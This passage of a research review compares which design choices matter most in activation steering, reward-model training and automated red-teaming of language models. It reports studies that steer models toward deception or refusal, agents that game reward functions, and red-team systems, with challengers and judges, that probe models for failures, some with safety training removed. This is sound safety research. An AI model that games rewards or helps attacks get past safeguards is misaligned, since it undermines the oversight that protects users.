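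But the restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of behavior and model, by up to 10.8 points. For the Golden Gate Bridge on Gemma 2 2B, the best layers were 24 and 25, and neither was among the 15. Most failures occurred where alignment at the last prompt token and alignment over the response had very different profiles across layers. When the correlation between the profiles was below 0.2, the researchers searched the top 15 layers from both, which reduced the failures from 8 to 4.

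Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a similar shortcut. They projected the activations for positive and negative examples onto the steering vector and calculated how well the two groups separate:

d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √((variance of positives + variance of negatives) / 2)

Searching 22 layers with five strengths at each layer took 110 runs. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 and, for written responses, achieved a median of 90% to 100% of the best improvement, depending on which tokens were used to build the vector. Using only the layer with the highest d′ was riskier, with a median of 89% for vectors averaged over the response but only 33% for vectors from its last token.

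### Which activations to use

The source of the activations can matter as much as the layer search. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied the text the model read and the tokens whose activations they used. They tested three models on 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing or talking nonsense. For each condition, they searched over layers and steering strengths and kept the best success rate. The table averages the results across models and vector methods.

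| Text | Last token | Mean of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Answer-only vectors, such as an angry vector built from angry text, did worst. Ye and colleagues argue that the most useful activations come from just before the model produces the behavior. Choosing the best settings after seeing the scores could have inflated the results, so they also chose settings on some questions and tested them on others. Prompt-only vectors from the last token still beat averaged answer-only vectors by 0.20 to 0.29, nearly as much as before.

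The paper doesn't report variance shares, but its complete results for Gemma 2 9B are enough to calculate them. The grid has five ways of turning activations into a vector, three kinds of text and two choices of token. The last column includes only the two methods that use differences between positive and negative examples.

| Factor | All five methods | Two difference methods |
|---|---|---|
| Vector method | 61% | 2% |
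| Text | 18% | 70% |
| Tokens | 1% | below 1% |
| Text × tokens | 3% | 19% |
| Other interactions | 16% | 8% |

The ranking depends almost entirely on which methods are in the grid. Three of the five include some weak options, such as averaging positive examples without subtracting anything, and these account for most of the variance due to method. A team that already plans to use differences should pay much more attention to the text.

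The choice of tokens matters, but its main effect is also small. With the two difference methods, using the last token scores 0.16 higher than using the mean when the text is only the prompt, but 0.17 lower when the text includes the answer. These differences cancel in the average, much as the drug's effects did in the lamb experiment. All these variance shares leave out the effects of layer and strength, because each score is the best from a search over them.

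Robertson and colleagues' preference for averaging over the response doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because they averaged only the response tokens, while Ye and colleagues averaged the whole text, including any prompt. Hundia and colleagues also tested averaging over the response. With the best layer and strength, their vectors from the last prompt token had a mean score of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.89 for the average over the response and 0.71 for the last response token. Based on a calculation from the 45 published best scores, token choice accounts for 37% of the variance, behavior for 18% and model for 2%, with the rest due to interactions and noise. The last response token is clearly a poor choice, but the evidence doesn't settle which of the other two is better.

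### Differences between behaviors

Behavior explained a much larger share of the variance in Robertson and colleagues' experiment, which covered 20 behaviors instead of five and a wider range of model sizes. An ANOVA of the best utility for each of the 60 behavior-model pairs attributes 61% of the variance to behavior, 28% to the model and 11% to the interaction and noise. Correcting for the number of behaviors reduces behavior's share to about 55%. Utility averaged 93 across the three models for a professional tone and 65 for evil. These differences remained after a search over layer, strength and three ways of averaging the vector, so a single bad default can't explain them.

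Bas and Novak compared steering a model toward a behavior with asking the same model to adopt it. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how strongly the responses showed the behavior.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

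They suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This may be right, but layer 15 may also have suited personality traits better than public figures. Steering also had side effects that these scores don't show. Average coherence was about 88 with prompting but 49 with steering.

Fan and colleagues tested 150 behaviors on three small models. Formatting behaviors, such as using emojis or capital letters, succeeded in only 7% to 15% of runs, compared with 13% to 30% for behaviors such as asking a clarifying question and 13% to 27% for personas and topics. These rates include every steering strength, even those far too weak or too strong, so a behavior that works well only within a narrow range of strengths gets a low rate. The researchers also varied the user's prompt and found that it affected the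 range of useful strengths less than the behavior did.

Steering that works on average can also fail on individual inputs. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of all test questions, and the proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

Researchers disagree about whether activations can predict these differences. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with better-separated positive and negative examples were easier to steer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) reports strong correlations of this kind, even after controlling for layer and dataset. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and success. Their result may differ because they measured the raw gap between the two groups, whereas d′ divides that gap by the spread within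 each group.

### Experiments that vary several choices together

To compare behavior, layer, strength and vector construction directly, researchers would need to vary all four in one experiment. Several studies come close.

| Study | Behaviors | Layers | Strengths | Vector construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundia and colleagues | 5 | 22 | 5 | 3 token choices |
| Ye and colleagues | 20 | 4 for reading, 4 for steering | Varied by method | 5 methods, 6 activation sources |
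| Fan and colleagues | 150 | 1 per model | 18 or 45 | 2 methods |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 4 | All at once | 10 | 4 methods |
| Robertson and colleagues | 20 | All, by search | 9 | 3 ways of averaging |

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered every layer at once in their main experiments, so they did not have to choose one. They used the steered responses to train classifiers that detect toxic, sycophantic or unfaithful text. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations produced better classifiers than ordinary prompting. They listed 14 settings that a steering experiment has to fix or vary, and varied four.

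Hundia and colleagues' design comes closest to a complete grid. It crosses all four choices on three models, for 4,950 combinations in the experiments with written responses. But it builds the vector only one way, by difference in means, and the paper reports results for selected layers instead of variance shares. Each score also comes from only 32 test prompts, so part of any apparent interaction would be noise.

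An ordinary ANOVA of those results would need no surrogate model, because every combination has a score. Robertson and colleagues ran about 30,000 evaluations, but their searches concentrated on promising settings, so their data would need functional ANOVA. Either analysis could estimate how much layer and strength matter across behaviors without new steering runs. Repeating the analysis on only the better configurations would also be useful, since the strongest interventions often produce gibberish and could otherwise account for most of the variance.

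## Which choices matter most when training a reward model?

The preference data and the base model seem to matter most for a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks. Which choices matter most can change when researchers use the reward model to train another model, and a choice that raised accuracy can make that model worse. The evidence comes from training sweeps and a few small grids. None is a full factorial experiment across the base model, data, loss, settings and seed of a preference-trained reward model.

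### From preferences to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, the base model, and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. The standard loss for training it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

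loss = −log P(chosen response beats rejected response)

If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither number, so this loss compares responses to the same prompt but doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

A team training a reward model chooses the base model's family, size and stage of training. It also chooses the source and amount of preference data, the loss (which may be a regression on ratings), and settings such as the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The random seed determines the new layer's starting weights and the order of the data.

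The simplest outcome to measure is accuracy, the share of test prompts for which the reward model gives the best response the highest score. Measuring it takes about eight minutes for a typical model with 8 billion parameters. The other outcome is the quality of the policy, the language model that developers train with the reward. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely while limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. Training a policy takes much longer than measuring accuracy, so most studies vary many choices only when accuracy is the outcome.

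### Forty base models on one dataset

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) tests whether Llama 3 models are a good default, since half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a popular accuracy benchmark, were built on them. The study trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, all on the same small dataset, HelpSteer2. It tried ten learning rates for each model, so a learning rate that happened to suit Llama can't explain the results.

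The best base model beat the Llama model of similar size by 3% to 14%, depending on the comparison. These are relative gains, so a rise from 80 to 88 counts as 10%. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families were consistently better than Llama. Because the study used the same data throughout, it can't show how much the base model matters compared with the data, or whether the same models would do best on another dataset.

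The starting model's stage of training also mattered. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B straight after pretraining scored 72.9. One built on a version with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, scored 84.2. Training that version further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, lowered the score to 81.6, and a final stage of reinforcement learning lowered it to 80.2.

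Testing 40 models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues tried to predict the best base models from results that developers had already published. Many single benchmarks correlated with reward model accuracy at 0.8 or more but were poor at identifying the top few models. A regression that combined four benchmarks with the number of parameters identified about 18% more of these top models. The researchers measured this on the same models they had used to fit the regression, so it may do less well on new ones. It could still help a team shorten a long list of candidates.

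### Base model and training data together

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, varied both the base model and the data. In most of their benchmark's six domains, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They trained 120 reward models, using 270,000 preference pairs from the Tulu 3 project, 80,000 from the Skywork collection, or both. The table shows the average score of the best run for each combination of data and smaller base model.

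| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Data accounts for 54% of the variance in these 15 scores, the base model for 34%, and interaction and noise together for 12%. With the usual correction for the number of levels, the shares for data and base model fall to 50% and 28%. The paper doesn't report variance shares, so these are calculated from the scores.

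The interaction matters because it can change which base model is best. Qwen was the worst of the five base models with Skywork data alone but the best with both datasets. A team that chose its base model using only Skywork data, and then added the Tulu data, would have rejected Qwen.

The average also hides large differences between domains. The same calculation for four of them gives very different answers.

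| Score | Data | Base model | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all six domains | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Factuality | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Safety | 46% | 46% | 8% |
| Math | 0% | 67% | 33% |

Skywork data lowered factuality by about 11 points compared with Tulu data but raised focus by about 15. In math, the three data mixes had almost identical averages, while Qwen was well ahead of the other base models, as it is on math problems generally. A team building a reward model for one purpose should therefore calculate each design choice's share of the variance for that purpose.

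These shares have some weaknesses. Some of the combined data's advantage may come from its size, since it is larger than either part and Malik and colleagues found that training on subsets lowered performance. Three of the five base models are versions of the same model. The researchers also searched settings most thoroughly on the first Tulu version, which may have put the others at a slight disadvantage.

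The two later Tulu stages were no worse than supervised fine-tuning when the researchers used both datasets, although Ahrabian and colleagues had found a four-point drop. The two studies used different preference data and different versions of the benchmark, so it isn't clear which difference caused the disagreement. In both studies, a base model with some fine-tuning was better than one with only pretraining.

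### Learning rate, epochs and seeds

Each score in the table above comes from the best run, so the table doesn't show the effect of poor settings. Malik and colleagues also published a small grid for one base model, the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B, with Tulu data.

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

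The learning rate accounts for 82% of the variance in scores in this grid, and the number of epochs for 3%. But most of the learning rate's share comes from its highest value, which gave the three worst scores. When that value is excluded, learning rate and epochs each account for 49%. The best number of epochs depends on the learning rate, since extra epochs helped at the two lower rates and hurt at the highest.

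The scores in this grid span 13.7 points, compared with 11.3 points across all combinations of base model and data. A bad learning rate can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a bad base model or dataset. But a rough search is enough to avoid a bad learning rate, and the two lower rates differed by only about three points.

Malik and colleagues list two pairs of reward models with identical settings. Scores differed by 0.9 points within one pair and 1.0 within the other, which gives a rough idea of the noise. If those differences are typical, the differences between the three Tulu stages are too small to interpret, but Llama's lead over them is probably real.

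Changing the random seed can change many of a reward model's individual judgments without changing its overall accuracy much, because new errors can be offset by new correct answers. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) retrained small Qwen3 reward models with different seeds and found that two models with the same configuration ranked 15% to 19% of response pairs in opposite orders. A policy trained on those scores would receive different rewards depending on the seed, even if the models were equally accurate overall.

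Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, scored the same responses with ten reward models that had the same configuration and training data. The ten scores for a response typically had a variance of about 4, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under a Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Some of the disagreement is harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change how it ranks responses. But the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores also varied substantially across the models, so they differed by more than a constant.

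Banerjee and colleagues made their ten models by training one reward model, freezing its base and attaching nine more scoring layers, rather than by retraining the whole model each time. They then trained all ten layers on the same data at the same time, so the layers' different starting weights probably cause much of their disagreement. With a frozen base, longer training would tend to make the layers more alike. Full retraining could produce more disagreement or less, and the retrained Qwen3 models are better evidence about the effect of seeds.

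### Preference data and the learning algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an earlier study by Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), is often the source for the claim that data matters more than the algorithm. Starting from Tulu 2 13B, they examined the preference data, learning algorithm, reward model and policy training prompts. They reported that good preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in math and 1.2% in general domains. Better reward models improved math by up to 5% but made little difference elsewhere.

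This ranking of best gains is not a variance decomposition. The 8% is the gain from training a model on good preference data, measured against the same model before preference training, while the 2.5% is the gain from one way of training over another. The gains also come from different tests. The researchers tried 14 datasets but only two algorithms, and the best of 14 options tends to look better than the best of two even if the options vary equally. A best gain also leaves out bad options. Training on preferences from Chatbot Arena's 2024 data cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, which would add a lot to the variance due to data but doesn't affect the 8%.

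Part of the study does allow a decomposition, because the researchers trained a policy with both algorithms on each of five datasets.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

Data accounts for 96% of the variance in these average scores, the algorithm for 3%, and interaction and noise for 1%. The original conclusion therefore holds within this grid, and more strongly than the best gains suggest. But a team that had already settled on UltraFeedback could gain 1.2 points by switching to PPO. PPO also improved coding by 2.9 points but reduced truthfulness by 2.5, a trade-off that the average scores hide.

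Later work suggests that the algorithm's effect depends on the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), gives a theoretical reason. DPO learns only from a fixed set of responses, so the data has to cover everything the policy might write. PPO generates new responses during training, so the data only has to cover those that the best policy would write. PPO should therefore have its largest advantage when the data lacks variety. With the newer Tulu 3 data, Malik and colleagues found a small difference. The best of their many PPO runs scored 60.7, compared with 60.3 for a DPO policy trained on the same preference data.

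### Why the most accurate reward model may not train the best policy

Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train policies with PPO, always starting from the fine-tuned Tulu 3 8B. They also tested best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N responses (here, 16) and the reward model picks one, without changing the policy. The table compares two base models with the same data, learning rate and number of epochs. The Llama figures are averages of two runs.

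| Base of the reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Training with the Llama-based reward model raised that by only about one point, compared with six for the Tulu-based one, even though the Llama-based model was better both on the benchmark and at picking responses. Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the Llama-based reward model and the policy, which come from different lines of fine-tuning. Every policy in the experiment started from the same model, so the result doesn't show that Tulu is a better base in general. Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe of a high-scoring reward model with a base that matches the policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model.

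Settings that mattered on the benchmark had almost no effect on the policy. Among the nine reward models that matched the policy and its training prompts, RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while policy scores ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The reward model that scored 49.8 was trained with the highest learning rate for three epochs, yet its policy reached 60.2. The best policy overall came from a reward model trained with the same learning rate for one epoch. A team that used the 82% share to justify a long search for the best learning rate would probably have gained nothing in PPO.

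A very inaccurate reward model is still harmful. Three reward models that the researchers trained on reversed preferences produced policies with scores between 38.0 and 56.4. Across the other 14, benchmark score and policy score have a correlation of −0.72. The researchers picked these models to cover particular cases, including mismatches, so this figure doesn't describe reward models in general.

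*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but PPO and similar algorithms also need the scores to be far enough apart. Reward variance measures this spread. It is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to responses the policy is likely to write. It is a property of one reward model and one policy, whereas ANOVA divides up the variance between experiments.

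Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three responses to a prompt, and two reward models score those responses on the same overall scale.

| | Worst response | Middle response | Best response | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0.127 |

Reward model A is perfectly accurate but hardly rewards the policy for preferring the best response. Reward model B makes one mistake but gives a strong signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

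constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reward model B's variance is 1,900 times A's, so if the constants are equal, the minimum time is about 12 times as long with A as with B. Low variance guarantees slow progress, but because these times are only lower bounds, progress can also be slow when variance is high. If the scores are wrong, the policy may quickly learn the wrong thing.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. If another policy mostly produces responses that A scores far apart, A could be the better reward model for training it. Razin and colleagues prove this and the result about accuracy for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, assuming exact gradients. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. The theory could help explain the Llama result above, but Malik and colleagues don't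 report the reward variance in their PPO runs.

If a reward model's accuracy can improve without improving the policy trained with it, the ranking of design choices can depend on which of the two is measured. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes, 13B and 70B, on either UltraFeedback or a larger mixture of datasets. They measured each model in three ways, so the variance can be decomposed separately for each measure.

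| Outcome | Effect of larger model | Effect of mixed data | Share for size | Share for data | Share for interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | +3.4 | +9.6 | 6.0% | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Best-of-N sampling | +3.3 | +0.5 | 90.5% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Policy after PPO | +0.4 | −0.8 | 19.0% | 76.2% | 4.8% |

Data looks most important for accuracy and PPO, and size for best-of-N sampling. But the mixed data raised accuracy while slightly lowering the quality of the policy. The interaction in the first row is large because mixed data raised the smaller model's accuracy by 18.8 points and the larger model's by only 0.3. The PPO shares are especially uncertain because there was only one reward model per combination and the four policies differed by only 1.2 points, so a large share there is a weak reason to prioritize a design choice.

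The choice of loss can also improve one outcome and worsen another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used reward models to select the best 30% of responses across many prompts, as a team might when filtering training data, which requires comparing scores between prompts. One version of their loss included a term that trained the average score for each prompt to match its average human rating, and another left this term out. Without the term, the larger models ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%). But the responses selected without it had ratings 0.118 lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

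### Five reward functions and five seeds

A crossed experiment can separate the effect of a reward from the randomness of training the policy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran one in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, but their rewards were short programs for agents in small simulated environments, not models trained on preferences. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs from a description of the task. In DoorKey, for example, an agent in a grid world has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, and the program might add a bonus for picking up the key.

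For each of four tasks, the researchers trained an agent with PPO on all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five training seeds. They treated both factors as random, estimated the variance components from the mean squares and set negative estimates to zero. Each share of variance is one component divided by the sum of the function, seed and residual components. The intervals come from a bootstrap that repeatedly resamples five functions and five seeds with replacement and recalculates the shares.

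| Task | Reward function | Training seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8 grid) | 96% (66–100%) | 0% (0–13%) | 4% (0–26%) |
| KeyCorridor (find a key in a corridor) | 50% (0–90%) | 0% (0–51%) | 50% (6–94%) |
| Reacher (move an arm to a target) | 19% (0–70%) | 23% (0–100%) | 57% (0–85%) |
| Hopper (make a one-legged robot hop) | 7% (0–63%) | 30% (0–81%) | 63% (13–93%) |

On DoorKey, the shares imply that the mean square for functions was about 120 times the residual mean square, since (0.04 + 5 × 0.96) / 0.04 = 121. Even at the bottom of the interval, the function accounts for two thirds of the variance. The other intervals are too wide to establish a ranking. Each combination also had only one run, so the residual includes any interaction between function and seed.

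Crossing the factors changed the estimates a lot. The researchers had first varied the seed with one function, and then the function with one seed. For the two robot tasks, this gave seed "shares" of 276% and 440%, because the variance with one function can be larger than the variance across all runs.

The function's share on DoorKey is so large because a function tended to work either very well or very badly. In the main experiment, agents trained with functions from a single attempt averaged a 58% success rate, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. One function gave a small reward for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles to collect it and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Retraining with another seed wouldn't fix a function like that. Writing three functions and keeping the one that did best in a short trial raised the average success rate to 92%.

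The 96% also depends on which model writes the functions and what information it is given. When Wang and colleagues gave a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a complete description of the environment, its first attempts had an average success rate of 99.5% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points. That would leave very little variance for a better reward function to remove.

On Hopper, training length mattered more than either factor in the grid appeared to. With the environment's ordinary reward, training for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 nearly doubled the average return, from 453 to 882. This effect could not show up in the crossed experiment's variance shares because training length was fixed for all 25 agents.

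## Which choices matter most in automated red-teaming?

The model that writes the tests seems to matter most for how many failures a red-teaming system finds, although much of the evidence comes from one unusually effective model. The judge can matter more than its main effect suggests, because average failure rates may be similar under two judges that differ in which tests they count as having found failures.

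### What a failure rate measures

In CART, the outcome is the failure rate, the share of the challenger's tests that the target fails, according to the judge. Other studies report an attack success rate, often the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds.

In an adaptive system, the failure rate describes the search as well as the target. After an initial scan of all the risk categories, CART chooses most categories by Thompson sampling, which balances little-tested options against those that have already produced failures. For a category with n tests and f failures, the system draws a random number from the distribution

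Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1)

and it tests the category with the highest draw. A category with eight failures in ten tests has an average draw of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for one with two failures in ten. In one run of 99 tests, 67% of the tests after the initial scan went to just two of the 12 categories. A failure rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that the target fails half the time in ordinary use. It also depends on the judge, since one that recorded two failures instead of eight would probably have sent the search elsewhere.

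### Forty-nine runs against one target

Zhang and colleagues used Kimi K2.6 as the target in all 49 runs. The table shows failure rates in percent, with challengers in rows and judges in columns.

| Challenger | Claude | DeepSeek | Gemini | GLM | GPT | Grok | Kimi | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.3 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 27.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek | 17.3 | 16.7 | 18.7 | 28.9 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 30.3 | 23.3 |
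| Gemini | 8.1 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| GLM | 12.8 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 21.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT | 27.7 | 73.7 | 77.0 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 57.8 |
| Grok | 18.3 | 23.7 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 38.7 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 25.8 |
| Kimi | 16.4 | 28.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 21.1 |
| Mean | 17.3 | 26.7 | 28.0 | 24.8 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 28.1 | 24.9 |

The choice of challenger accounts for 73.9% of the variance and the choice of judge for 5.6%. But GPT-5.5 is 33 points above the overall mean as a challenger, while the other challengers are all within about 12 points of that mean. GPT-5.5 alone contributes 77% of the challenger sum of squares, and leaving it out gives a very different split of the variance.

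| Source of variance | All seven challengers | Without GPT as challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 73.9% | 40.2% |
| Judge | 5.6% | 21.8% |
| Interaction and noise | 20.5% | 38.0% |

The last column is recalculated from the published matrix and is not a result from the paper. The judge's share roughly quadruples because the total sum of squares falls by 81%, while the judges' sum of squares falls by only about a quarter. With the usual correction for the number of levels, using the leftover variance as the error term, the judge's share rises from 2% to 14% and the challenger's falls from 70% to 33%.

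The first column gives a team good reason to use GPT as the challenger if it can. Once it has chosen GPT, the 5.6% is no longer relevant. The failure rate in GPT's row ranges from 27.7% with Claude as the judge to 77.0% with Gemini, so the choice of judge matters most with the best challenger. A team that can't use GPT would do better to look at the second column, where the challenger still explains the most variance but the judge also matters somewhat.

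### Interaction, noise and feedback

With only one run per pairing, the leftover variance mixes real interaction with noise. The runs with GPT as the challenger had 285 tests each. If every run had that many independent tests, sampling noise would account for about 7% of the leftover variance, or 17% without GPT. But an early failure influences later tests, so two runs with the same models could differ by much more than this estimate implies.

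Zhang and colleagues show that the failure rate in each GPT run changed by no more than 1.5 points between 225 and 285 tests. This is evidence that each run had settled, but not that a second run would settle at the same rate.

Two other experiments help separate the judge's scoring from its influence on the search. In one, all seven judges scored Kimi's responses to a fixed set of prompts, and the failure rates they reported ranged only from 0% to 5.5%. In the other, six models reviewed 282 verdicts from a run in which Kimi played all three roles, and they agreed with 98.9% of the pass-or-fail decisions. If judges agreed this closely on GPT's tests, nearly all of the 49-point range in GPT's row would come from differences in what the searches tested. But neither experiment used GPT's tests, which may have produced more borderline responses.

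Some independent evidence supports the importance of the challenger. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of challengers and targets, and used a separate judge that had no influence on the search to score the final results. The challengers' average success rates rose almost linearly with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The choice of judge inside the search made no difference when the challenger had many attempts.

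Panfilov and colleagues first removed the challengers' safety training, so refusals to take part couldn't explain the differences. But in CART, some of the gap between challengers could reflect how willing each model was to write tests. The larger study also found that success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the challenger, so the best challenger for Kimi may have much less of an advantage against a stronger target. An experiment with only one target can't test this.

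### Varying the target as well

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) varied all three roles, calling the challenger the auditor. Its tool, SimpleAudit, runs conversations based on eight Norwegian scenarios and gives the target a safety score from 0 to 100. The targets were three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in its standard version and in a version that other developers had altered to stop it refusing requests. The auditors and judges were Qwen3.5 models in four sizes. The researchers ran each combination ten times. Judges of different sizes scored the same saved conversations, so, unlike in CART, the judge couldn't influence the tests.

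They report partial eta squared, or SS_factor / (SS_factor + SS_residual), so the values in each column don't add up to 1.

| Role | All targets | Altered targets only | Standard targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The target has the highest value in every column. With all targets included, the confidence intervals for the auditor (0.21–0.39) and the judge (0.18–0.34) overlap too much to rank the two. In CART, by contrast, the challenger had a much higher value than the judge. One likely reason for the difference is that CART's challengers came from seven developers, while these auditors were four sizes of one model.

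The judge's 0.25 here is a partial eta squared, so it isn't directly comparable with the judge's 5.6% in CART. The partial eta squared for CART's judge is 5.6 / (5.6 + 20.5) = 0.21, which is close to 0.25. For CART's challenger, it is 0.78.

The judge's partial eta squared rises from 0.25 to 0.69 when the targets are all standard models. Because partial eta squared excludes the variance between targets, the residual must have shrunk relative to the judge's effect. Ordinary eta squared would make the judge look more important simply because similar targets reduce the total variance.

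Suppose, for example, that a strict judge takes 20 points off the scores of two safe models but nothing off the scores of two unsafe models, which are already near zero. The judge's average effect across all four models is 10 points, which is wrong by 10 points for every model. An analysis without interactions puts those errors in the residual. The sums of squares for judge and residual are then both 200, so the judge's partial eta squared is 0.5. With only the two safe models, the judge's sum of squares is 400 and the residual is zero apart from noise, so partial eta squared is close to 1.

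Something similar probably happened in the real experiment, since Gautam and colleagues found that stronger auditors lowered the standard models' scores but hardly changed the altered models' scores. Their published values also imply that when they analyzed only the standard models, the residual fell from roughly 36% of the variance to 8%, while the judge's ordinary share rose from about 12% to 18%. These percentages are approximate because the design is unbalanced.

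The role that deserves the most attention also depends on the goal of the test. A judge that is equally strict with two targets changes both scores but not the difference between them, while a stronger auditor can change the difference. Adding GPT-5 as an auditor and judge raised the auditor's value from 0.28 to 0.39 and lowered the judge's from 0.25 to 0.18. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the standard models all received similarly low scores, so the test barely distinguished them. A team looking for as many failures as possible may want the strongest auditor, but a team comparing models needs one that leaves room for their scores to differ.

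A team still can't choose just any judge. The smallest judge gave a minor or passing rating to 44% of the failures that GPT-5 rated serious. The two largest Qwen judges did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 differed from its own earlier verdicts by this much in 4% of cases.

Gautam and colleagues also analyzed Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that scores conversations on 38 dimensions. On the "admirable" dimension, the judge had a higher partial eta squared than the target (0.26 compared with 0.20). A high value for the target shows that a score depends on the model being tested, but not that the score measures safety. On "unprompted bizarre behavior", the target had a value of about 0.5 and the other roles were below 0.03, yet the dimension was useless for telling standard models from altered ones at two of the three model sizes (AUCs of 0.39 and 0.54).

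### One success rate for a whole family of tests

Red-teaming methods have settings of their own, such as the prompt template and the number of rounds. Papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. Variant sensitivity is the gap between the best and the average configuration, relative to the best:

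variant sensitivity = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

Union coverage is the share of harmful requests for which at least one configuration succeeded. The researchers tested two families of methods on 100 requests.

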